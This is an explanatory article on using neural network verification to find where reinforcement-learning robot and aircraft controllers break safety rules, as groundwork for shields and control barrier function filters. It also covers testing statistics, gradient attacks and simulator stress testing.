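# Finding the unsafe states of a reinforcement-learning controller with neural network verification before building a safety filter

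## Learned controllers, safety filters and the reason to map unsafe states first

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that turns what the system senses into an action and is now usually a neural network. Such policies can drive cars and fly drones in simulation and sometimes in the real world, but a policy that did very well in training may still choose a disastrous action in a situation it never met there. Engineers therefore often add a safety filter, a component that runs alongside the policy, checks its actions, and replaces or adjusts the dangerous ones. Before building the filter, they can look for where the policy goes wrong using neural network verification, a family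 of methods for proving statements about every input in a region.

### A robot with four distance sensors

In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained policies on their benchmark Particle World, in which a simulated robot has to reach a target in a walled arena without hitting anything. At each step the policy receives eight numbers, each scaled to between 0 and 1: the distances to the nearest obstacle on the left, on the right, above and below, the robot's two coordinates, and the target's two coordinates. These pass through two layers of sixteen artificial neurons, and the network outputs four numbers, one for each direction. The robot moves in the direction with the largest number, and that number sets the length of the step. During training the robot received a reward of 5 for reaching the target and −1 for a collision,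 and either event ended the episode.

The state of a system is the full set of quantities needed to predict what it will do next. The policy's input usually contains less information. The Particle World robot receives only four distances, not the layout of the arena. This happens to suffice because the robot can move in only four directions and has a sensor for each. Corsi and colleagues also trained a more realistic robot that can turn while it drives and takes seven laser readings spaced 30 degrees apart. An obstacle can stand between two of its beams, where no analysis of the network's inputs will reveal it.

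An unsafe input is one at which the policy's output breaks a written rule, here roughly that the robot must not step further than the free distance in that direction. The rule covers a single step, which is enough for a robot that moves by plain displacements but not for most machines, because they have momentum. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, give the example of a drone that has not hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. Its state is already unrecoverable, though perhaps no single action from then on can be blamed for the collision.

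A controller can complete many trials without a collision and still have unsafe states. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 policies and kept the five best, which reached the target in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and did not collide in 100 random trials. A verifier then found unsafe inputs in all five. The verifier searches every combination of eight numbers, including some that no real arena would produce. But at least some failures do occur when the robot runs, since the same five policies collided at rates between 0.21 and 0.62 per cent in another measurement without protection.

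### Why a cost limit in training does not settle the matter

Training usually maximizes average reward, so eliminating rare crashes barely improves the objective. With the rewards above, and ignoring the usual discount for later rewards, a policy that crashes in one episode out of a thousand and otherwise reaches the target earns an average of 4.994 per episode instead of 5.

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps safety out of the reward. Each undesirable event adds to a separate cost, and the agent maximises reward while keeping the expected cost of an episode, $\mathbb{E}[C]$, within a budget $d$. This still limits only the average, so individual episodes can exceed the budget. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) gives the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, so it meets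 a budget of 25 even though one episode in ten incurs four times that amount.

The example is plausible. When Tetteh and Fleming ran five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. On the only task where they ran all five, four exceeded the budget even on average. The fifth met it with a mean cost of 19, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It had also more or less stopped doing the task, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best policies.

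Researchers know this, and some methods limit more than the mean. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) distinguishes the standard algorithms, which all constrain an expectation, from newer ones that limit the cost at each state or aim to keep within the budget almost surely. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) replaces the cumulative limit with a condition that must hold at every step. Results so far depend on the task. Tetteh and Fleming could bring the worst episodes within budget for simulated running robots without losing performance, but in navigation among dense hazards, four families of stricter constraints ruined the return before the worst episodes came close to the budget. Even when training appears to meet a stricter objective, that does not show what the finished network will do at an input it has never seen.

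### Two kinds of safety filter

A safety filter does not require a good policy. In the ideal case that Hsu and colleagues describe, the filter intervenes only when an action would take the system out of the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which some controller could keep the system safe forever. Actual filters use a smaller set and differ in how they represent it.

A shield works from a formal specification, such as "never collide", and a model of the environment. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, explains the computation with a delivery drone on a grid, where the wind may push the drone off course. The computation starts with a list of the cells in which the drone has hit a building. It then repeatedly adds every cell from which the wind can force the drone into a listed cell, whatever the drone does, until the list stops growing. The listed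 cells are unrecoverable. From any other cell, the drone has at least one action that keeps it out of the listed cells whatever the wind does. At runtime, the shield either offers the policy only such actions or lets the policy choose and replaces its unsafe choices. Where no action is free of risk, a shield can instead use probabilities and block any action after which the risk of failure within a fixed number of steps would exceed a threshold.

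The computation takes time proportional to the size of the model, so it can be slow for realistic models, which have many states. The guarantee also depends on the model's accuracy. If an unsafe state is labeled harmless in the model, the shield will let the system enter it.

A control barrier function describes the protected set by a formula instead of a list. Suppose the state $x$ changes at the rate $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, $f$ is how the system drifts when the action is zero and $g$ is how the action moves it. Choose a smooth function $h$ that is zero or positive on the states to protect and negative elsewhere. Then $h$ is a control barrier function if, for every state $x$ in the region considered,

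$$\sup_{u \in U}\; \nabla h(x)^{\top}\bigl(f(x) + g(x)\,u\bigr) \;\ge\; -\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr).$$

Here $U$ is the set of actions that the motors can deliver, $\nabla h(x)$ is the gradient of $h$, and the product on the left is the rate at which $h$ changes under action $u$. The $\sup$ takes the highest rate that any available action can achieve. The function $\alpha$ is strictly increasing, with $\alpha(0) = 0$. The condition requires that some available action always keep the safety margin $h$ from shrinking too fast, and the closer the margin is to zero, the more slowly it may shrink.

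A set is forward invariant if a system that starts inside it never leaves it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, state the theorem that if $h$ satisfies the condition and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary of the set, then any sufficiently regular controller whose actions all obey the inequality makes the set forward invariant. The safety filter applies this theorem by replacing the policy's proposed action at each moment with the nearest action that obeys the inequality. Finding that action is a small optimisation problem (a quadratic program) that a computer can solve quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, demonstrated the method on cruise control and lane keeping.

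Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall and must stay at least 0.2 metres away from it. Let $h$ be the distance to the wall minus 0.2, let the action be the speed $v$ towards the wall, and let $\alpha$ multiply by 1 per second. The margin $h$ shrinks at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes $v \le h$. The robot may approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 1.2 metres from the wall, but only at up to 0.1 metres per second when it is 0.3 metres away. If the policy outputs 0.5 metres per second at 0.3 metres, the filter reduces it to 0.1. A larger multiplier would let the robot approach faster and slow down later. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) uses a discrete-time version of this multiplier to tune the filter, from acting only when the next step would leave the set to intervening early and gently.

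If the action is a braking force instead of a speed, the same $h$ no longer works, because a fast robot near the wall cannot change its speed at once and no available force satisfies the inequality. A good $h$ has to take into account speed as well as distance. For a complicated machine with limited motors, the engineer has to find such a function, and this is most of the work of building the filter.

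### What a map can do for the filter

The most modest use of a map is to decide when to switch the filter on. In the Particle World experiments, a shield that checked every action changed only 5 to 11 per cent of them but made each episode take more than thirty times as long to compute. If a verifier has proved that the policy obeys the rule throughout a region of inputs, the check is redundant there, so Corsi and colleagues leave the shield off. This saves computing time but does not make the system any safer, because the shield was already sound everywhere.

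A map can also help define the set of states that the filter protects. In *Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues (2025) look for regions of sensor readings in which a navigation policy tends to choose an action that causes a collision. They remove these regions from the set of permitted states and build a barrier function around the rest. The map must be much more reliable for this use, because an error in it becomes an error in the definition of safety. Removing bad inputs also does not make the remaining set forward invariant, and the map alone cannot show whether it is. The drone that is flying too fast, for example, can leave that set without passing through any input at which it breaks a one-step rule.

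Finally, the map may show that the policy needs more work before it is worth filtering. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists further training in the high-risk regions among the uses of such maps, along with estimating how much risk remains. A verdict of "unsafe" is of little help here, since all of the hundreds of policies that Corsi and colleagues analysed failed by that standard. An engineer would want to know how much of the input space the failures cover.

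### When no map is needed

There is a serious case for building a safety filter without mapping the unsafe states first. The drone's shield and the wall-following speed limit above depend on the system's dynamics, not on the policy. Such a filter can guard any policy, including a half-trained one, and it stays valid when the policy changes. A map describes one network, so it has to be remade after retraining.

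Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter's frequent interventions need not spoil learning. They assume that every episode starts inside the maximal safe set and that the filter is perfect, meaning it always returns a safe action and never alters an action that was already safe. Under these assumptions, the agent stays safe throughout training, learning algorithms that would otherwise converge still do so, and the best policy in the filtered environment, when run through the same filter, performs as well as the best safe policy. In their experiments on standard simulated tasks, filtered agents had no safety violations during training and performed at least as well as unfiltered agents by the end. They recommend training and deploying with the most permissive filter available.

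A perfect filter may not be available, because it requires the maximal safe set, and the exact methods for computing that set require too much computation as the number of state variables grows. *FAITH* (2026) trains a filter for high-dimensional robots alongside the task policy, without first mapping the unsafe states, but the learned filter is another neural network that would have to be verified.

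Other filters avoid the computation by relying on a backup manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. Before letting the policy act, the filter simulates a short stretch of the policy followed by the backup, and if the result is unsafe it switches to the backup at once. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a filter can override a policy that would have stayed safe by itself, because it tests only whether the backup would succeed. For instance, the policy might have steered round an obstacle that was too close to brake for. Knowing how the particular policy behaves over whole trajectories would prevent some of these interruptions, but a map of its one-step errors is not enough to justify leaving it alone.

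An engineer who has a fast, permissive filter can run it at every step without mapping the unsafe states first. Mapping is worth the effort when the filter is slow or overcautious, or when the engineer still has to decide whether to deploy the policy at all.

### How to judge a map

In a simple example, a policy has two inputs, and all possible inputs fill a square divided into 100 equal cells. The policy breaks the rule in an irregular region with an area of 20 cells, but the engineer does not know where this region is. A mapping method returns two boxes that do not overlap, each defined by one interval per input, and labels both unsafe. The first box has an area of 10 cells and lies entirely inside the region. The second has an area of 8 cells, of which 6 are inside the region and 2 are outside.

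Coverage is the share of the true region that the boxes contain, which here is 16 of 20 cells, or 80 per cent. Purity is the share of a box that matches the box's label, so the first box is 100 per cent pure and the second is 75 per cent pure. Raising one tends to lower the other. For example, a single box around the whole square would have 100 per cent coverage but only 20 per cent purity.

Methods that work by sampling give results with a confidence level. Suppose a method draws random points from a box, finds that all of them are unsafe, and concludes with 99 per cent confidence that the box is at least 99.5 per cent pure. The purity figure means that up to 0.5 per cent of the box may have the wrong label. The confidence figure means that if the box were less pure than this, and the method were repeated with new random points, it would wrongly accept the box at most one time in a hundred.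 Neither figure is the probability of a crash, which depends on how often the robot visits the mislabelled part.

A verifier is a program that either proves that a region contains no unsafe input or returns one. It is sound if its "safe" verdicts are always correct, and complete if it always reaches a verdict, given enough time. A program that always returned "don't know" would be sound but useless. One that tested a million random points and declared the region safe if none were unsafe would be complete but not sound, because the points could all miss a small unsafe area.

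Which of these measures matters most depends on what the filter does with the map. If it switches on only inside the boxes labelled unsafe, the 2 safe cells inside them cause a few needless checks, while the 4 unsafe cells they miss leave the robot unprotected. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues likewise allow their barrier function to label safe states unsafe, but not the reverse. If the method instead returns boxes labelled safe and the filter runs everywhere else, low coverage only wastes computing time, while an impure box, which includes some unsafe states, lets a dangerous action through.

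## Writing down what counts as unsafe

A verifier analyzes only the network, so an engineer has to restate a safety requirement, such as avoiding collisions, as conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. The precondition $P$ specifies which inputs to search, and the postcondition $Q$ specifies which outputs to look for. By convention, $Q$ is usually the negation of what the engineer wants. The verifier then searches for an input $x$ that satisfies both $P(x)$ and $Q(N(x))$, where $N$ is the network. It returns SAT (short for "satisfiable") if it finds such an input, called a counterexample, and UNSAT if it proves that none exists.

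### The rule for Particle World

In Particle World, where the largest output sets both the direction and the length of the step, the length is that output times 0.055. If the four outputs are 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.0, the third direction wins and the robot moves up by 0.8 × 0.055 = 0.044. This is unsafe if the nearest obstacle above is less than 0.044 away. Let $x_0,\dots,x_3$ be the four distance readings and $y_0,\dots,y_3$ the outputs for the same directions. For direction 0, the unsafe condition that Corsi and colleagues give to the verifier amounts to

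$$y_0 \ge y_1,\qquad y_0 \ge y_2,\qquad y_0 \ge y_3,\qquad 0.055\,y_0 > x_0 .$$

The first three inequalities mean that the controller chooses direction 0, and the last means that the step is longer than the free distance. The other three directions have similar conditions, and an input is unsafe if it meets the full condition for any direction. The only precondition is that all eight input values lie between 0 and 1, so the search covers the whole input space.

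Part of the answer follows from the rule alone, without examining the network. If no output exceeds 1, no step is longer than 0.055, so a violation requires a reading below 0.055. For four independent readings spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them are at least 0.055 is $0.945^4 \approx 0.80$, so at least one reading is below 0.055 in about 20 per cent of the input volume. Even a policy that always drove at the nearest wall at full speed would be safe in the other 80 per cent, so a report that a policy is "80 per cent safe" would not show that it avoids walls.

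Corsi and colleagues typically counted a violation only when the wrong action's output was the largest by a given margin. A map made this way slightly understates the unsafe region, because the robot would still take the wrong action if its output were the largest by less than that margin. The encoding also assumes that the robot always takes the action with the largest output. A policy that picks its actions partly at random, as many do during training, can take a forbidden action at an input the verifier has marked safe.

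### A rule for a robot that turns

In Mapless Navigation, the more realistic benchmark, the network has two outputs, a forward speed $y_0$ and a turning speed $y_1$. The rule against hitting an obstacle in front is broken when

$$x_3 - 0.17 < 0.015\,y_0 ,$$

where $x_3$ is the reading of the middle laser beam. The factor 0.015 converts the speed into a step length, and 0.17 is a clearance, perhaps the robot's radius. At a forward speed of 1 the robot needs a reading of at least 0.185. At a reading of 0.15 it breaks the rule even if it stands still. Unless the precondition excludes such readings, every policy with outputs of ordinary size fails, and the verdict carries no information about the policy.

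The other four rules forbid turning towards a nearby obstacle that lies 30 or 60 degrees to one side. No rule covers the two outermost beams, at 90 degrees, and no rule forbids driving straight on when the obstacle is slightly to one side. Suppose 0.17 is the robot's radius, and a narrow post stands 0.2 away at 30 degrees to the left. The post is only 0.1 to the side of the robot's path, so the robot will hit it by driving straight ahead, without breaking any of the five rules. Corsi and colleagues accept that their rules may not cover every collision, and promise only that the robot obeys the rules.

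### How the translation goes wrong

Most verifiers read rules in a text format called VNN-LIB, which lists bounds on the inputs and conditions on the outputs. The network is in a separate file. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the format can only express queries about whether some input satisfies the conditions, so the engineer has to negate the rule by hand.

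Safe and unsafe outputs are easy to mix up when writing a postcondition. The survey by Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini defines the postcondition as the set of unsafe outputs, but its worked example uses the safe ones. In the example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and must not drive forward, and the postcondition is that one of the two turning actions scores higher than the forward action. Under the survey's definition, the robot would violate safety whenever it correctly turned away.

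The rule can also be too strict. *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli, 2023) writes the same requirement as $y_0 < y_1, y_2$, so the forward action must score lower than both turns. But the robot won't drive forward if even one turn scores higher. With outputs of 2 for forward, 3 for left and 1 for right, the robot turns left and is safe, but the output violates the formula.

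*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 1.0 of the format had no formally defined syntax, so verifiers implemented incompatible variants. Users also could not state whether the numbers were exact reals or the rounded numbers that a computer uses, although a proof about one need not hold for the other. Version 2.0 fixes both problems. It also lets a query apply the same network more than once, which an engineer needs to write a rule about two consecutive steps.

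Some mapping methods simplify the rule further by adding a node to the network. For example, to check that $y_1$ is always less than $y_2$, *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi et al., 2023) adds a final node that computes $y_2 - y_1$. The method then only has to find where this number is positive and where it is negative.

### Where the searched region comes from

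Corsi and colleagues could search the whole input space of Particle World because it has only eight dimensions and one simple rule applies everywhere. If a controller has more inputs, or the rule makes sense only in certain situations, the engineer has to choose a smaller region to search.

The definition of an unsafe state can come from expert knowledge. The oldest benchmark in the field is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft in which neural networks recommend turns. The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. For example, the network must not output "clear of conflict" if another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Cordeiro and colleagues describe how to write this property as a set of intervals for the network's five input measurements and a condition on its output.

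Such a region can be far smaller than its description in words. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli give the following box for a robot with an obstacle in front, where $x_0$ to $x_4$ are laser readings from one side to the other:

$$x_0, x_4 \in [0.95, 1],\qquad x_1, x_3 \in [0.03, 0.08],\qquad x_2 \in [0, 0.05].$$

The goal may be anywhere, but the box restricts each of the four readings other than $x_2$ to an interval of width 0.05. A plain reading of "obstacle in front" would be $x_2 \le 0.05$ with any values for those four, so the box contains only $0.05^4$, or one part in 160,000, of the inputs with an obstacle that close in front. A robot facing a flat wall, with low readings on several beams and middling ones at the sides, is probably outside the box, in which case a proof that the policy is safe in the box would not cover it.

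An expert could write more boxes, but Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli note that earlier work used only three to five rules, because each rule requires precise knowledge of the robot's size and speed and of the obstacles it will meet. Writing such rules may be impossible for a four-legged robot with many joints.

Their alternative, called CROP, collects the rules from collisions during training. When the robot does something unsafe, CROP takes the state just before, $s_{t-1}$, and the action the robot chose there. It replaces each value $x_i$ in that state with the interval $[x_i - \varepsilon,\, x_i]$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The new rule forbids that action throughout the resulting box. For distance readings, the box extends towards closer obstacles. CROP then merges similar rules for the same action by taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound for each input.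 It keeps two rules apart if, on some beam, at least one of them has a dangerously low interval and the two intervals are more than a threshold apart. This prevents CROP from merging a rule for an obstacle on the left with one for an obstacle on the right, which would produce a meaningless box.

Merging boxes adds inputs that nobody observed. For example, merging $[0.75, 0.80] \times [0.70, 0.75]$ and $[0.85, 0.90] \times [0.85, 0.90]$ gives $[0.75, 0.90] \times [0.70, 0.90]$, which has six times their combined area. This is harmless when the merged box is a region to search, because the verifier will check the extra inputs, but using the box as a rule may forbid an action that is safe for those inputs.

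CROP uses its rules as a penalty during training and discards them after each episode, so it does not by itself leave a catalogue to verify. The evidence that collected rules are better than hand-written ones is also mixed. In an arena not seen in training, policies trained with five hand-written rules averaged 84.9 collisions, compared with 1.8 for CROP. But policies trained with a plain penalty for each collision and no rules averaged 2.4, only slightly more than CROP.

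To map the unsafe states of a finished policy, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues log the states that led to collisions during training and define a region around each by hand. They later use these regions to build their barrier function. This method directs the search to failures that really happened, including some that an expert would not have thought of, but it leaves out any that the robot never ran into during training. The finished policy also differs from the half-trained policies that caused most of the collisions, and may fail in places where they did not.

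The last state before the collision may also come too late. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) retrains policies on failures that a verifier has found, starting from earlier states because the policy can no longer recover at the failure itself. It goes back ten steps for a cart balancing a pole, and as many as 200 for a car that has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. CROP always goes back one step. This suits a robot that can stop at once, but with a heavier machine the mistake may have happened much earlier.

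### What a correct rule still leaves out

Even with the right rule and the right region, a machine with momentum can crash without breaking a one-step rule, like the drone that flies too fast. Suppose a robot chooses an action every tenth of a second, moves at 1 metre per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs half a metre to stop. At 0.3 metres from a wall, it obeys the Particle World rule because its next step of about 0.1 metres is shorter than the free distance, but it can no longer avoid the wall.

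Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, found the same problem in the aircraft benchmark. They analysed the networks together with the motion of the aircraft, under favourable assumptions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every recommendation immediately, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their search usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the two aircraft came within 500 feet at the same altitude. In one encounter, the network recommended a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, as a sensible one-step rule would require, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2019 paper, describes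 input-output properties like this rule as "only sanity checks".

A one-step rule can do better if it accounts for the machine's motion. If speed is an input, the engineer can require that the stopping distance after the next action never exceed the free distance. The same 2019 paper cites earlier work that derived rules of this kind for aircraft. The engineer then has to prove separately that obeying the rule at every step keeps the system safe. Other methods follow the policy and the machine together over many steps, but they require much more computation.

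The robot can also miss objects that fit between its laser beams. Two beams 30 degrees apart are $2r\sin 15^\circ \approx 0.52\,r$ apart at distance $r$, so at one metre the robot can miss an object half a metre wide. Marzari, Trotti and colleagues use fifteen readings around the robot, each the average of the measurements within a cone. This detects objects between the centre lines, but averaging can hide how close they are. If an object at 0.2 fills a quarter of a cone and the rest of the cone reads 1, the average is 0.8, which looks safe.

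The opposite problem is that the input box contains many inputs that no real arena would produce. Suppose that the Particle World arena is one unit wide, with readings and coordinates in the same unit. A robot at horizontal coordinate $c$ can then read at most $c$ on its left and at most $1 - c$ on its right. If the values are drawn uniformly at random, both conditions hold with probability $\int_0^1 c(1-c)\,dc = 1/6$. The vertical direction gives another factor of 1/6, so less than 3 per cent of the input box is geometrically possible. Among the possible inputs, the share with at least one reading below 0.055 is $1 - 0.89^6$, or about 50 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent of the whole box. The percentage of the input volume that is unsafe is therefore a poor guide to how often a robot will be in danger.

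Cordeiro and colleagues describe this as a general difficulty, because the inputs a network receives in operation are usually a small part of its input space, and in most cases nobody can define that part precisely. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), counterexamples found by searching the whole space are therefore often of little value. *VeriFlow* (2024) proposes training a second model on the data and using it to restrict the search to typical inputs.

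This remedy is risky for a safety filter because dangerous states are often rare, and a model of typical inputs may leave them out. The inputs a controller receives also depend on its actions, so retraining the policy can make the model out of date. It seems safer to exclude only inputs that geometry rules out, such as a left reading greater than $c$. The map may still label some impossible inputs unsafe, but this won't affect the filter at runtime because the robot will never encounter them.

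### A controller small enough to solve by hand

It helps to have an example in which the exact unsafe region is known. Consider a robot that drives in a straight line and receives two numbers between 0 and 1, the distance $x_1$ to an obstacle ahead and the distance $x_2$ to its goal. Its policy is a network with a single neuron, which outputs the length of the next step:

$$s(x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 0.5) + 0.1 .$$

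ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The robot thus takes steps of 0.1 when the goal is near and up to 0.6 when it is far away. The step length does not depend on the obstacle. An input is unsafe when the step exceeds the free distance, $s(x_2) > x_1$. With the obstacle at 0.3 and the goal at 0.9, the step is 0.5 and the input is unsafe. If the goal is at 0.6 instead, the step is 0.2 and the input is safe.

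For a given $x_2$, the unsafe values of $x_1$ run from 0 up to $s(x_2)$, so their share is $s(x_2)$ itself. The unsafe share of the whole square is the average step length:

$$\int_0^1 s(x_2)\,dx_2 = 0.1 + \int_{0.5}^{1} (x_2 - 0.5)\,dx_2 = 0.1 + 0.125 = 0.225 .$$

Exactly 22.5 per cent of the inputs are unsafe. The unsafe region is a strip of width 0.1 where $x_2$ is at most 0.5, and above that it widens steadily to 0.6. Because one edge is slanted, no finite set of boxes can match the region exactly.

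The figure of 22.5 per cent greatly understates how dangerous this controller is. If each step shortens both distances by its own length and the robot keeps going until it reaches the goal, it will hit the obstacle from every state in which the obstacle is closer than the goal, because the controller ignores the obstacle. These states make up half of the square. From the safe input above, with the obstacle at 0.3 and the goal at 0.6, the robot takes a step of 0.2 and then one of 0.1. Both steps obey the rule, but the robot is now touching the obstacle, with the goal still 0.3 away.

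## What simulation and attack searches find and what they miss

The robot in the last example hit its obstacle after two permitted steps. A check of single inputs misses this crash, but a simulator shows it because each run continues until the robot arrives, crashes or runs out of time. The simplest way to look for unsafe states is to run the policy many times from random starting states. Engineers can also guide the search by following the network's gradient to a bad input or by steering the simulator towards a crash. All these methods can find unsafe states, but they cannot prove that a policy has none.

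### What a clean test record means

A simulation test needs the policy, a simulator and a way to draw random starting situations. It returns the share of runs that failed and a recording of each failed run. If no run failed, the true failure rate may still be above zero, and a short calculation gives how high it could plausibly be.

Let $p$ be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that all $n$ of them succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The zero-failure bound at 95 per cent confidence is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have a probability of only 5 per cent:

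$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because $\ln 0.05 \approx -3$. The failure rate can still be about 3 per cent after 100 clean runs and about 26 per cent after ten. Lowering the bound to one failure in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, give the general version, which replaces $(1-p)^n$ with the probability of seeing $k$ failures or fewer. One failure in 100 runs raises the bound to 4.7 per cent.

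The bound holds only for the kind of situation the tests sampled. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) notes that engineers usually evaluate a learned policy under its training conditions, where it looks highly reliable. Of 1,152 simulated trials designed independently of the training, only 16.9 per cent were acceptable, meaning the controller completed the manoeuvre and handed back the car in a recoverable state.

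Selecting policies by their test records also invalidates the bound. If each of 250 policies crashed in 3 per cent of runs, about 12 would still complete 100 test runs without a crash by luck. An engineer who picks the policies with the best records has to test them again with fresh runs.

### Clean trials and unsafe inputs in Particle World

The five Particle World policies of 2024 had no collisions in 100 trials, but they had unshielded collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent in a later table, and a verifier found unsafe inputs for all of them. These rates are well below the 3 per cent that 100 collision-free trials can't rule out. A policy that collides in 0.21 per cent of episodes has an 81 per cent chance of completing 100 episodes without a collision, and at 0.62 per cent the chance is still 54 per cent. An engineer would need to run the safest policy for about 1,400 episodes to have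 a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one collision.

This assumes that the rates are per episode, which Corsi and colleagues do not state. The same table gives the shield's interventions as a share of actions, so the collision rates could be per action too. The robot's steps are short, so an episode probably takes at least twenty actions. With twenty actions per episode, a rate of 0.62 per cent per action would mean a collision in about 12 per cent of episodes, and the chance of 100 trials without a collision would be about four in a million. The rates are therefore almost certainly per episode, and since a collision ends the episode, they give the share of episodes that end in one. They must also come from more runs than the 100 trials, because one collision in 100 trials would give a rate of 1 per cent.

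The verifier's result is consistent with both figures, because the verifier returns "unsafe" if even one input in the input space is bad, however rarely the robot encounters that input.

### Gradient attacks

Random runs spend most of their time in harmless situations. An engineer who has the network's weights can instead calculate how to change each input to make the output worse. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs the network, a region $B$ to search, and a function $m(x)$ that is positive when the input $x$ breaks the rule. For a box, it works as follows:

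1. Start at a random point in the box.
2. Compute the gradient of $m$, which shows whether raising each input would raise or lower $m$.
3. Move every input by a fixed step $\eta$ in the direction that raises $m$.
4. If an input has left the box, set it to the nearest value inside. This is the projection.
5. Stop if $m$ is positive. Otherwise go back to the second step, and after a set number of rounds start again from another random point.

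In symbols, each round computes

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_B\bigl(x^{(k)} + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\nabla m(x^{(k)})\bigr),$$

where $\Pi_B$ is the projection. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the same update for regions of other shapes.

The one-neuron controller from the previous section shows how PGD succeeds and how it fails. Here $m = s(x_2) - x_1$, the step length minus the free distance. The box contains all inputs with $x_1$ between 0.2 and 0.4, and $\eta$ is 0.1. From the safe input $(0.3, 0.6)$, PGD lowers the distance to the obstacle and raises the distance to the goal. It reaches $(0.2, 0.7)$, where the robot takes a step of 0.3 with only 0.2 free.

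The search fails when it starts at $(0.3, 0.4)$. The neuron's output is zero there and stays zero under small changes to $x_2$, so the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is zero. PGD moves $x_1$ down to 0.2, the edge of the box, and gets stuck at a safe input, although $(0.2, 0.9)$ is unsafe. Restarting solves the problem here because half of all starting points lead to an unsafe input. In a larger network, such starting points may be a tiny fraction of the region.

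For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 image classifiers and similar networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and to resist attack everywhere else. They then discarded every planted point that a stronger attack could find, which left 206 inputs that break the rule but that the attacks miss. These inputs also exposed bugs in three well-known verifiers, which had declared some of the networks safe. Most trained policies are probably easier to attack, since nobody has trained them to hide their failures, but an engineer can't tell from a failed attack whether a policy is safe or has failures that the attack missed. Verifiers often run an attack first because it takes less computation than a proof, and begin the proof only if the attack fails.

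An attack can also imitate faulty sensors. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) uses PGD to alter the readings of a power-grid controller, keeping them within a small distance of the true state while pushing the controller towards the action with the lowest predicted value. If the attack succeeds, a small measurement error can cause a bad decision. This may happen even if the controller satisfies the rule whenever its readings are exact.

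### Steering a simulator towards a crash

PGD on a single input cannot find a crash that develops over many steps. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argued that ordinary testing is also very inefficient at finding rare catastrophes and can create a false sense of safety. Adaptive stress testing deals with both problems by training a second agent to make the first one fail. As *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes the method, this adversary chooses disturbances such as gusts of wind or sensor noise at each step, and treats the simulator as a black box. Its reward is higher for runs that end in failure and for disturbances that are likely to occur. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the goal as

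$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t \in E,$$

where $a_0,\dots,a_t$ are the disturbances, $s_0,\dots,s_t$ the resulting states and $E$ the set of failures.

For example, a drone might crash after one gust of four standard deviations or after three consecutive gusts of two standard deviations each. If gusts are independent and normally distributed, the probability density over three steps is proportional to $e^{-16/2} = e^{-8}$ for the single strong gust and to $e^{-12/2} = e^{-6}$ for the three weaker ones. The weaker gusts are about seven times as likely, so the adversary should learn to produce those.

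The search returns the most likely crash the adversary found. A more likely one may exist, because the adversary is also trained by reinforcement learning and can end up with a mediocre strategy. If it finds no crash, it may just have learned badly. The zero-failure bound does not apply to its runs because they are neither independent nor typical.

### Estimating how often rare failures happen

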